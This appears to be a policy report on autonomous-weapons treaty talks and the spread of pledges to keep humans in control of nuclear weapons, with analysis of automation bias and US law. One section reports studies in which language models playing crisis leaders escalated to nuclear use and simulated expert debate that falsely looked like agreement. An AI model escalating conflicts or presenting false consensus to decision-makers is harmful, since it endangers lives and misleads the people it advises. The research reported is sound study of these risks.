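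Opponents and undecided states hesitated for different reasons. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose how to keep human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. India wanted more time to deliberate and exchange practices, and warned against stigmatising the technology. It had voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

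China said that it supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all, but its position is further from the treaty camp's than this suggests. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which, among other things, would be impossible to switch off once started and would learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could sign the ban and give up very little.

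Britain, Japan and South Korea are American allies that could build advanced autonomous weapons. In September all three stressed broad agreement or keeping the major powers involved, and none asked for a treaty. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would accept a different mandate for the sake of consensus. The Philippines, which also has a defence treaty with the United States, wanted negotiations.

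Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its highest count yet in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Even so, 98 is about half of the UN's members, well above Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third. But the 98 did not include several of the states that can build the best autonomous weapons.

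*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most states then backed Schialer's plan, but by Thursday evening the draft included alternatives to two of its terms: "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither was in the text by half past three.

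The members agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after drafting the instrument whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any member can block that decision.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Earlier mandates give the Swiss view a little support. In 2021 the group already had the task to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 its task became to work on the elements of an instrument, and now it is to work on the instrument itself. In five years the members have moved from discussing measures to drafting a document, but they are no closer to agreeing that it should be legally binding.

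### Preventing a rule without winning the argument

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for the result, but reports that the last objections came from Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms and had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week. Since either country could have blocked a treaty mandate alone, the effect of the American position is hard to judge. Russia had obstructed meetings by itself in 2024, when the United States was still voting for the resolutions in New York, and might well have done so again. It would have done itself more diplomatic harm, though, as the only major power holding out.

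This influence differs from the spread of the Pentagon's principles to NATO, because the votes suggest that few states came to share the American view of a treaty. The United States limited what the others could do together in a forum where they needed its consent, so it did not have to threaten or persuade them.

By blocking, the United States can still affect what other governments say. Because every text needed American approval, Brazil and Singapore now praise an agreement on "control and human judgment". Future negotiators will probably start from that phrase and from the distinction between a specific group and a category of targets. Governments that wanted a stricter standard have therefore adopted some of the American one. They accepted it because they could not otherwise get any text, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they believe in it.

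The power to block a treaty is also limited to forums that decide by consensus. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada led talks outside it that produced the 1997 treaty banning them, and Norway led similar talks that produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The United States joined neither treaty. In 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. Løvold expects the states that want rules on autonomous weapons to look for a similar way around the consensus rule.

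Small and middle powers have supplied most of the ideas and much of the diplomacy for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, a week after the United States published its Political Declaration, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. West African and Caribbean governments later issued similar appeals, and Austria hosted a world conference on the subject in 2024. No leading military power held this position, so these states did not copy it from one.

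## How the promise of human control over nuclear weapons spread

The promise that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons is simpler than any treaty on autonomous weapons, and it has spread faster. Between June 2022 and May 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states made or endorsed some version of it, according to the Arms Control Association's list of wordings. The list has no entry for the other two, Israel and North Korea. The United States asked other governments to make the promise, but Britain published one first. The seven governments have not all promised the same thing.

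### An American proposal and a British pledge

The proposal for an international promise goes back at least to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created in 2018. In January 2021 it recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission regarded this as existing American policy and wanted the Pentagon to say so in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. It also wanted Washington to seek similar statements from Russia and China. It accepted that nobody could verify such statements but thought they could still be stabilising.

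Britain promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The pledge allows AI in those systems as long as politicians stay in charge. At the same time, four months before the United States published its own national pledge, Britain strongly encouraged the other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments.

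In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and over the critical steps before and after it. They also promised, without mentioning AI, to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) argue in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the two promises together imply some restraint in using AI for nuclear command.

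The US Nuclear Posture Review used almost the same words in October, but it promised a human "in the loop" instead of the joint paper's "human control and involvement". The Biden administration had now done what the commission had recommended 21 months earlier.

Britain published the promise before the United States did, but the idea may not have started there. The Pentagon sent Congress a classified version of its posture review in March 2022, three months before the British strategy came out. That version may already have contained the promise, and British officials may have known about it. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles, and the two countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons under a treaty since 1958. This close contact would also have let the British suggest the idea to the Americans. The published documents don't show who persuaded whom.

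### Deciding, informing and executing

Suppose that software classifies radar and satellite data as a missile attack and alerts the president without an officer checking the result, and the president then orders a nuclear strike. A government that had promised only human control over the decision would have kept its promise, because a person decided. The United States would probably have broken its own, since it has also pledged to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the decision. Its pledge also covers actions critical to "executing" the decision, which are the steps between the president's order and the launch.

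The wordings fall on both sides of this line:

| Date | Who | Wording | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | US commission on AI, as advice | "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The weapons, with no steps named |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Critical steps before and after the decision |
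| October 2022 | United States | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | The same |
| September 2024 | Endorsers of the Seoul summit text | As in the joint paper of August 2022 | The same |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
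| 2025 | Pakistan | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, of an unspecified kind |
| 2026 | Russia, in an unofficial translation | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters | The whole field, with no steps named |
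| May 2026 | United States | "in all cases – a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" a president's decisions | Steps before and after the decision |

The wider promise assumes that a president or prime minister makes the decision, and requires people to take part before and after it. This follows the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications, which Su and colleagues explain includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. In China the term refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems. A government that accepted "informing and executing" would adopt an American view of the process as well as an American rule.

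Congress promised less than the Pentagon. Its defence policy law for 2025 protects human action only in carrying out the president's decision, and does not mention the information behind that decision. The Trump administration returned to the wider promise in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. The report dropped "all actions critical to", which might allow more automation within each stage, but added "in all cases", which suggests the opposite. It is hard to tell whether officials meant to change anything.

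### The sentence that the United States took out

The American declaration on military AI could have extended the wider promise to dozens of countries. The first version, from February 2023, repeated the wording of the joint NPT paper in the second of its twelve measures. The version that other states endorsed that November omitted it. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official who launched the final version, said consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion".

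Some governments understandably fear legitimising nuclear weapons. A state without such weapons has no nuclear decisions of its own to keep under human control. If it endorses a rule about how other states should inform and execute theirs, it may seem to accept that such decisions can be proper. This would have been awkward for Austria, for example, which belongs to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

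The deletion made little practical difference to the United States. Of the first group of endorsers, only Britain, France and the United States were known to have nuclear weapons, and all three had made the same promise in 2022. Russia and China, the states whose promises Washington most wanted, were not going to sign an American declaration with or without the sentence. But the United States lost the non-nuclear endorsers' support for the promise, which might have put some moral pressure on Moscow and Beijing.

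Ten months later, the "Blueprint for Action" of the Seoul summit on military AI repeated the sentence almost word for word. It added that the sentence did not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which partly answered the earlier objection. The sentence was also only a small part of the text, and some of the states that endorsed the document had never made any statement about nuclear command.

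The phrase about "informing and executing" is so distinctive that the Seoul drafters must have taken it from the joint paper or from a text based on it. The result isn't purely American, because Britain and France co-wrote the joint paper and Britain co-hosted the summit. The United States had dropped the sentence from its own declaration, so the British or the South Koreans may have done more than the Americans to bring it back.

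Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Seoul text. Three of them had written the original phrase. The fourth, Pakistan, had never endorsed the American declaration, so its agreement is the best sign that the wider promise could spread beyond American allies.

### How China came to agree

Washington had already been trying to get a statement from Beijing on human control of nuclear weapons before China refused the Seoul text in September 2024. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would make decisions on nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials held their talks on AI in Geneva later that month but issued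 no joint statement. In July China suspended separate talks on arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this a change of course for China, which had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months and had avoided a public declaration on AI. The month before, the Biden administration had tightened its own rules in a national security memorandum that barred using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures.

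One possible explanation is that the Americans persuaded the Chinese government that AI in nuclear command was dangerous. They had asked repeatedly, had a channel through which to argue their case, and eventually got a statement close to what Dean had requested. American and Chinese specialists had also met since 2019 in unofficial talks on AI and security, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. But one might expect a government convinced of the danger to accept some limit on how AI gathers and presents information, where much of the danger lies, and the Lima statement contains no such limit.

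Chinese policy before 2024 explains the content of the statement better. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China proposed that every state set up a mechanism to keep humans accountable. Ethical guidelines from its science ministry that year called for AI to always remain under human control, and China repeated the phrase in its 2023 proposal for global AI governance. Xi could therefore agree to human control over a nuclear decision without changing any policy. The Arms Control Association quotes a sentence from China's November 2025 white paper on arms control that again refers to human control and "ultimate responsibility" in general terms, without repeating the wording from Lima.

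But existing policy can't explain the timing, because China could have made the same statement in May or September. Its refusal in Seoul may have had nothing to do with the nuclear sentence, since the text contained many other recommendations. If the sentence was the obstacle, the difference between the two wordings matters, because at Lima China didn't have to promise anything about warning. A state with a smaller arsenal may fear missing a surprise attack on its missiles, which gives it a reason not to rule out automated warning.

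Bargaining could account for the delay. China lost nothing by waiting, and a statement that Washington badly wanted was worth more if Xi gave it personally to an American president than if a Chinese delegation signed it alongside 60 others. It is less clear what Xi received in return. Biden had nine weeks left in office, and two weeks later his administration tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Perhaps Xi wanted to record one area of agreement before Donald Trump took office. An outgoing president was also a safe partner, because he could not use the statement to draw China into the formal nuclear negotiations it had long avoided.

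Most likely, China already accepted the principle of human control, and American pressure got it to apply that principle to nuclear weapons in public. In exchange, the United States settled for a promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, much less than its own promise covered. American policy therefore seems to have had a limited influence on what China said, and there is no sign that it changed how China runs its nuclear forces.

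### Pakistan, India and Russia

Pakistan made the next statement, in its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI. It noted that some states had publicly committed themselves to human control over nuclear decisions, supported the principle, and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. This is the only one of the later statements that openly refers to other governments' earlier promises, so it is the clearest evidence that the promise spread outside the Western alliance.

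Even so, Pakistan did not repeat the words it had endorsed in Seoul. It used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" and mentioned only decisions. It seems to have made the nuclear promise part of its long-standing support for a ban on autonomous weapons. It may also have been thinking of India, which had refused the Seoul text and said nothing comparable.

India made its promise in February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri spoke to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. India had settled the main point long before. Under the nuclear doctrine it published in 2003, only the civilian political leadership can authorise a nuclear strike, which already implied that a computer could not. Misri's promise is therefore not clear evidence that the norm spread from Pakistan to India, or from Washington to both.

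Russia's government prefers to make its promises about human control unilaterally. In a comment on the UN resolution on military AI, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. It opposed putting "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements because international law does not define these terms. It later said in its report to the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment were decisive in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders.

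Russia made this statement two years after Dean's appeal and gave no sign that it was answering him. The word "judgment" is weak evidence of American influence. It also appears in the American standard for autonomous weapons, but it is an ordinary word and here comes from a machine translation. The setting is a more plausible influence. At NPT conferences, the recognised nuclear powers face many governments that want them to disarm, and the three Western powers had set a precedent in 2022 by offering those governments a promise about human control. France recalled its 2022 commitment in its report to the 2026 conference. Russia had reason to avoid looking less responsible than its rivals, whatever it thought of their policy.

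### What Trump and Xi agreed

The second Trump administration kept the nuclear promise while rejecting most international texts on AI. It also discussed AI with China at three meetings between the two presidents in 2026. During the first, in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was ahead, according to *China Economy* (2026). He doubted that China would be talking in the same way if it had the lead.

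This may explain why China wanted to talk, but it does not show that the ideas came from the United States. A country that is behind has good reason to ask for limits on the country ahead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi visited the White House in September, he pressed for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

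The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways in that interview, using "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. He said first that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

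An agreement about any military decision would cover even a single drone strike and be stricter than the Pentagon's directive. An agreement about launching major operations would be much weaker, because a general could satisfy it by ordering an attack and leaving everything else to machines. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. On the weaker reading, the two presidents agreed to something that Biden and Xi had already said about the gravest case, the use of nuclear weapons.

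No written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His proposal concerns AI in general and uses words China has used since 2021, and the account records no reply to it from Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two men's positions, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

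On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that could have put the promise of human control in writing. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints it in full. The three leaders repeated the 1985 statement against nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI. All three governments had by then said something about human control in nuclear matters, so a sentence on it should have been easy to agree on, but either nobody proposed one or somebody objected.

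The promised dialogue could still produce such a sentence. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders gave no time frame for the dialogue, and that China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. According to the same article, Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

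An episode from September is a reason for caution about Bessent's report. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced then that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, the official Chinese account of Xi's remarks still used "artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account attributed "super intelligence" to Trump. Bessent may likewise have mistaken a general remark by Xi, or a polite lack of objection, for an agreement.

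He may also have been right. Leaders often agree on things in private that their officials leave out of public accounts, and human control of military decisions fits what both governments had said before. The United States does not seem to have traded access to chips for the agreement. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. But the Lima statement is much better evidence of a shared position, because both governments published it in nearly the same words.

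### American pressure and leaders' own reasons

In order of events, the United States was ahead of every nuclear-armed state except Britain. France made its promise jointly with Washington, and the other four spoke after the Americans had begun to ask. But the gaps were long. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states had made the promise by August 2022, which meets the one-third threshold that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest for a cascade, and a fourth joined them two years later. With so few states, neither the threshold nor the pause means much.

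The shared wording is strong evidence of copying, but only within a small group. The phrase about informing and executing went from the joint paper into the American posture review, the first version of the American declaration and the Seoul text. Outside the three Western powers, no nuclear-armed state has used it in a statement of its own. Nearly everyone uses "human control", so the term doesn't show where a government got it.

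The United States has not yet abandoned its promise of human control over nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell whether other states would keep theirs if it did. The closest evidence is that India, Russia and China all made statements after January 2025, when American diplomats had largely stopped promoting common texts on military AI. They evidently did not need constant American encouragement. The Trump administration renewed the promise while turning down other common texts, presumably because it saw human control of nuclear weapons as in its own interest.

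Any leader has reasons to keep the launch decision in human hands, because giving it to a machine would mean surrendering a leader's greatest power and risking a war that nobody chose. In China, launch authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Soviet Union went further towards automation than any other state is known to have done. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the system they built left the final step to officers in a bunker, even though there was no American norm to follow.

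Even without American pressure, the nuclear-armed states would probably have kept humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though fewer might have said so in public. The wider promise, which also covers informing and executing that decision, is a better test of American influence, because a leader can keep the decision while computers do nearly all the work of informing it and carrying it out. China accepted human control only over the decision when it dealt directly with Washington. Pakistan endorsed the wider promise in Seoul but mentioned only decisions when it wrote on its own behalf.

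## What the nuclear promise covers, and whether a human in the loop is enough

The Lima statement by Biden and Xi promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the United States, Britain and France have also promised it for actions critical to informing and executing that decision. Applied to the steps from warning to launch, the two wordings give different results:

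| Step | What AI might do | Promise about the decision alone | Promise that adds informing and executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Spot launches in radar and satellite data | Not covered | Permitted if people are involved |
| Assessment | Combine the data and judge whether an attack is under way | Not covered | Permitted if someone checks the result |
| Planning and targeting | Find targets and match weapons to them | Not covered | Unclear |
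| Advice | Summarise the evidence and rank the options | Not covered | Permitted if people are involved |
| Decision | Order a strike | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Transmission and launch | Check and pass on the order | Not covered | Permitted if people are involved |

Both wordings keep AI out of only the decision itself. The wider one also requires people to take part in the other steps, but no government has explained which actions are "critical" or how much involvement is enough. Su and colleagues likewise found that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

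An officer who approves a computer's warning is involved, even if the officer never sees the original sensor data. The promise also does not specify how sensitive the computer should be. A state that fears missing a surprise attack may make its software react to weaker signals. It will then get more false alarms, and a person will check each one.

Planning is the hardest step to classify because staff do most of it long before a crisis. The American president chooses among options that planners have prepared. If software picked the targets for one of those options two years earlier, it is debatable whether that counts as an action critical to informing the president's decision. AI could also update the targets during a crisis as mobile launchers move, so the president might approve an option whose targets kept changing after the briefing.

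Even the ban on letting a machine decide to launch has a loophole. A leader could order in advance that software launch the missiles if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital. A person would have made that decision, though perhaps months earlier and without knowing the circumstances. The Lima wording might allow this fully automatic launch, but the wider promise would rule it out because nobody would take part in executing the order.

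### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

Both wordings also leave out conventional weapons, although AI could make some of them a threat to nuclear forces. Submarines and mobile launchers protect a state's ability to retaliate because an enemy cannot find them all. If software can find them in sonar data and satellite images, conventional precision missiles might destroy a launcher. Su and colleagues warn that this could give a state a reason to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis before it loses them.

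Both sides have this worry. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors threatened American missile submarines, and made the case for mobile land-based missiles as a remedy.

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may also prepare to launch them on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. Its leaders then have only minutes to decide and depend even more on the warning system. Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of the Chinese missile force, has said that China can already retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. Su and colleagues found no direct link so far between AI and plans to launch on warning, though several nuclear-armed states have explored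 using AI for early warning.

In the May 2025 conflict, India attacked Pakistan with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles that had AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan has an interest in stressing the danger of Indian strikes, and the lack of time was due more to the missile's speed and the short distance than to its software. Still, a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would not have prohibited the strike.

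### A person present but not in control

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had mistaken the jet for a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew decided to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked communications equipment that would have let them see the wider airspace. The Tornado's own identification system had probably failed as well. Although a human was in the loop, the computer's mistake largely determined the decision to fire.

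All three weaknesses could recur in nuclear command. The president may have less than ten minutes to decide, which is too little time to reopen the analysis behind a warning. Staff may come to trust a system that has worked for years but has never faced a real attack. An enemy could also tamper with its training data, and Su and colleagues note that opaque software would make the resulting errors harder to notice.

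An independent source matters because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the odds of a real attack are

odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × (0.999 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

About 99% of alarms are therefore false, even though the system is very rarely wrong. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises the alarm, the odds that the attack is real rise by another factor of 9,990, to about 100 to 1.

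If the two systems instead share software, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the second alarm only doubles the odds of a real attack, raising its probability to about 2%. An officer would see two alarms whether or not the systems shared software. In a crisis, an attack is more likely even before any alarm, so an alarm is more credible, but leaders are also readier to act on a false one.

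Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, too few for an American first strike. He would have had much less reason to question it if the system had shown him only a verdict that an attack was under way, with a probability attached. A human in the loop is therefore a better safeguard if that person has time, sees the underlying evidence and can compare it with a source that does not share the machine's errors. None of the national promises requires all of this. The paper that the three Western powers submitted in 2022 comes closest, because it separately promises leaders enough time.

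### Experiments on people and language models

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use a machine's advice, in a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI, with varying descriptions of the adviser's competence.

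People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow the machine. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers. A short introduction to AI may therefore leave officers more prone to automation bias than no training, although the experiment did not test a training course.

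The participants were ordinary adults whose mistakes had no consequences. Officers who watch for missile launches have years of training and work in teams with set procedures, which might reduce the bias. They also work under orders and time pressure, which might increase it. The experiment shows that people's knowledge of AI affects how they use its advice, but its results cannot be used to estimate how often a warning crew would accept a false alarm.

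Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries, choosing among actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

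Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a similar study of three newer models in February 2026. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. One model was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because deadlines are unavoidable in nuclear command.

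The 95% figure does not show that the models were more dangerous than people, since no human leaders played the same games. A game built around nuclear threats may also encourage players to carry them out. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared people with models, though in a crisis that was not mainly about nuclear weapons. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional conflict between the United States and China in teams, then gave language models the same scenario.

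The humans and the models agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and its instructions. When the researchers asked a model to simulate a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A model used this way to advise a president could lead the president to think that several experts had weighed the options when there had been no real disagreement.

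These games test models as decision-makers, the role that governments have promised not to give them. A better test of the promise would give trained officers advice from sound and faulty software, vary the time they have and the other sources they can consult, and count how often they catch the errors. The officers would still know that no missiles were coming, so laboratory results can show which conditions weaken human control but provide little evidence of how often it would fail in a real crisis. The Tornado case is a single incident, but it shows that trained crews in combat can make this kind of mistake.

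### What American law requires

Section 1638 of the US defence policy act for fiscal 2025 was the first American law on AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association quotes its central statement that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. A person who only watches and could object would not satisfy the principle, so for this step the law is closer to a human in the loop than a human on the loop.

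But the section is a statement of policy that uses "should" and sets no penalty. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, interprets the policy in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final decision. The quoted words neither forbid such uses nor set conditions for them.

The draft bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 is firmer. According to the Arms Control Association, it would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would probably close the conditional-order loophole, since software that judged whether the conditions had been met would in effect be deciding to launch. The bill would still allow an officer to act on a machine's warning and the president to choose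 from a machine's list of options.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons in a separate bill on 2 June, but the committee left it out of its draft. The ban would address targeting, the step that the international promises leave most unclear. A president could check whether a strike order was intended but would have little chance of noticing that software had chosen a wrong target. The objection to a broad ban is that software has long helped with nuclear targeting, so the ban could remove tools that planners already rely on or that reduce civilian deaths. Its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined AI.

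An earlier bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, would have barred spending on autonomous systems that launched nuclear weapons, or selected targets for them, without "meaningful human control". It did not become law. The committee's draft keeps that bill's ban on launch decisions but omits its rule on targets. American lawmakers have thus had as much trouble as diplomats extending the promise beyond the launch decision.

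### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it:

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| For | None |
| Against | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
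| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm this control, put it into practice and ensure that these systems do not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

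Britain, China, France, Pakistan and the United States refused to support the resolution, although all five had already promised some form of human control and the resolution quotes every promise except Pakistan's. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, told the First Committee that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the same statement, the three governments repeated their promise about human control in informing and executing decisions.

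Their objection has some basis. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but does not discuss whether AI could improve warning or give leaders more time. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have explained more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

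RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan objected that the text overlooked risks outside nuclear command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. After the BrahMos strikes six months earlier, Pakistan had good reason to want conventional weapons included.

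RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers also wanted to keep the resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour. This explains their votes better than a dispute over benefits alone. A government can word and interpret its own promise, but the resolution would let other states set the standard and ask for evidence. Mexico, which led the resolution, had tried to reassure the nuclear powers by telling the committee that the text created no new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt complained that the drafters had given up much of their ambition and that the nuclear powers had "turn[ed] their back" on them anyway.

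The Trump administration's dislike of UN rules on AI may have contributed to the American vote against the nuclear resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects that vote with the American complaint about a "global governance regime". But the United States made that complaint about the other resolution, on military AI in general. Britain and France supported that resolution and still opposed the nuclear one, so hostility to UN discussion of AI cannot explain all three votes.

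India and Russia made statements on human control in the months after the vote, much as the resolution had urged. The published wording of their statements does not mention the resolution, so the timing is weak evidence that it influenced them. If it did, the pressure came from states without nuclear weapons, over American opposition.

### Checking a promise about software

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's bases and count missiles and warheads. A promise about human control concerns software and procedures, which are much harder to inspect. A state could show visitors a console where an officer has to approve each warning, then install a program that approves them automatically. States would also be reluctant to let rivals examine the system, because they might learn how to jam or deceive it.

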